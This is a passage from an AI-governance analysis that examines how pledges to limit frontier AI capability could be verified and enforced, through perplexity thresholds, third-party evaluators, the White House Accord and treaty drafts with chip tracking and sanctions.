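Such a rule must also distinguish serious lapses from trivial ones. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, but considered the risk minimal. If admitting these lapses had entitled every competitor to relax its own safeguards, Anthropic would have had good reason not to disclose them.

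### A shared limit without a penalty

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to compare models by perplexity, a signal that all developers could watch and that measures how well models predict text. On his logarithmic scale, lower values mean better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to resolve open mathematics problems with a model at about 0.76, and it expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further.

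This is more precise than a promise of "comparable safeguards", but developers use different test data, as Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose they agreed on a minimum of 0.70, and one company's data gave readings 0.05 lower than everyone else's. A compliant model at 0.74 would then read 0.69 and set off an alarm. If the data shifted readings the other way, a forbidden model at 0.69 would read 0.74 and never set off an alarm. Pooling several quarters of readings would not remove these errors, because they would be the same every quarter.

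Pachocki also notes that a model can become more capable by reasoning through a problem in steps, even if its perplexity does not improve. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. According to InfoCom, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. An independent body could reduce some of these problems by testing every company's models on the same secret data, although step-by-step reasoning would still require separate tests.

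On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, starting with evidence that they could monitor their models well enough. InfoCom notes that the company did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments might play. The proposal therefore includes a signal and a rough threshold, but no response to violations.

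### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

Two commitments from September 2026 could make such signals more reliable. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI. Amodei had also called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate, but letting in evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own.

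Evaluators inside a company could see training records and test safeguards that outsiders know only from published reports. In the shared example, if they reduced p from 0.05 to 0.01 and raised q from 0.5 to 0.8, the likelihood ratio would rise from 10 to 80, and the highest value of an agreement from 0.944 to 0.994. However, ANI's account describes no commitment by either company to respond to a bad report about the other, and if an alarm has no consequences for a company, even a perfect evaluator would not deter it from breaking its pledge.

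In practice, a bad report would probably hurt the company, because it might drive away customers or bring in a regulator. With evaluators this accurate, a loss of about 0.63 quarters' worth of compliance would deter a violation, compared with 1.11 under the standard alarm. A company may care enough about its reputation for a bad report to cause a loss that large. But concern for reputation deters violations only if customers and regulators learn what the evaluators found. If the evaluators reported only to the company that hosted them, its competitors would know no more than before.

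The evaluators must also be able to criticise their host without losing access. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to approve the external reviewers of the company's risk reports. This gives management less control over who the reviewers are, but a competitor might still prefer evaluators chosen by someone outside Anthropic.

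At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

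An auditor could improve the signal by checking whether a company follows its own controls. But if each company writes different controls, a rival could pass with much weaker safeguards than OpenAI's, and OpenAI would not know. The auditors would also need detailed records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the signing, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

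The accord may therefore improve the signal, but it adds no enforceable response to a violation. A board committee could correct a lapse inside its own company, and the overseer could embarrass a company in public. Neither would make the other signatories' restraint depend on whether that company had kept its pledge.

### Two plans for governments

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has much stronger monitoring and a harsher response. Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and would pause six years later.

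| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A in Gan's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval required above 10²² | Frontier development stops at the level of top human experts |
| Monitoring | Chip tracking, inspectors with access to chips, national intelligence | Declared compute, chip counts, audited data centres, transparent research |
| Challenge inspections | On a 24-hour timeline after a credible concern | Not covered |
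| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware | Not covered |
| End of the restrictions | When superintelligence can be developed safely | Scheduled restart in 2040 |

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. They made it small so that it could change the rules quickly. In a dispute between the two, however, the accused country would help judge its own case. If each member had a veto, neither would expect the council to punish it, but without vetoes a false alarm might lead to sanctions that the accused country could not stop.

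Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier for these chips, 16 of them would reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which training is forbidden. An ordinary company that failed to register 20 chips would break the rules without coming close to a dangerous training run. Inspectors would probably find many such cases, so the parties would have to distinguish them from a government hiding thousands of chips.

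In a separate summary of its draft agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says that any state or group "credibly moving towards" superintelligence would face increasingly severe measures, whether or not it belonged to the agreement. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy models and hardware. Unlike two powers that suspend a compute pledge, coalition members could punish a violator without resuming forbidden training. But the team accepts that states might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted they could stop a forbidden project. The final threat could therefore still be grim trigger.

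A 24-hour inspection would be far quicker than the nine months it took to get American inspectors into Kumchang-ri. But the team doesn't explain in its summary whether sanctions must wait for the inspection, who lifts them if inspectors find nothing, or how an accused state can clear its name. Whether sanctions wait matters because, in the earlier example of an alarm followed by an inspection, waiting for confirmation made mistaken punishment ten times rarer.

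The rules could also change during a training run. When delay would pose a security risk, the coalition's technical body could adjust the compute thresholds immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the council objected. If a power had started an approved run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the technical body then lowered the ceiling to 5 × 10²³, the power would have to abandon the run or become a violator, unless the new ceiling exempted approved runs. The technical body needs this freedom because better algorithms can make a fixed ceiling unsafe, but an exemption or a short period for shutting down would prevent some false accusations.

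A violator could not escape penalties by leaving the agreement, which loosens one of the earlier limits on sanctions. A withdrawing state would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. But these terms would give a state that fears a false accusation more reason not to join. To attract members, the proposal includes access to the coalition's computing clusters and, for poorer countries, help with the cost of monitoring.

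Plan A would allow training runs only in audited clusters. The power meter tested by Kimpson and colleagues suits a ban on all training elsewhere, but inspectors would still have to deal with innocent work that resembles training and with small research projects whose owners did not know about the rule.

Gan's summary of Plan A contains no procedure for such cases. If the innocent country restarted development after any finding, as in Gan's own model, a false finding would end a pause that both countries had kept. The planned pause also lasts 60 months, more than three times the 18.9 months that a pause can be supported in Gan's main example. Its scheduled end would give an innocent country a fixed date for resuming development, but would not restore a pause that a false alarm had ended in the first year.
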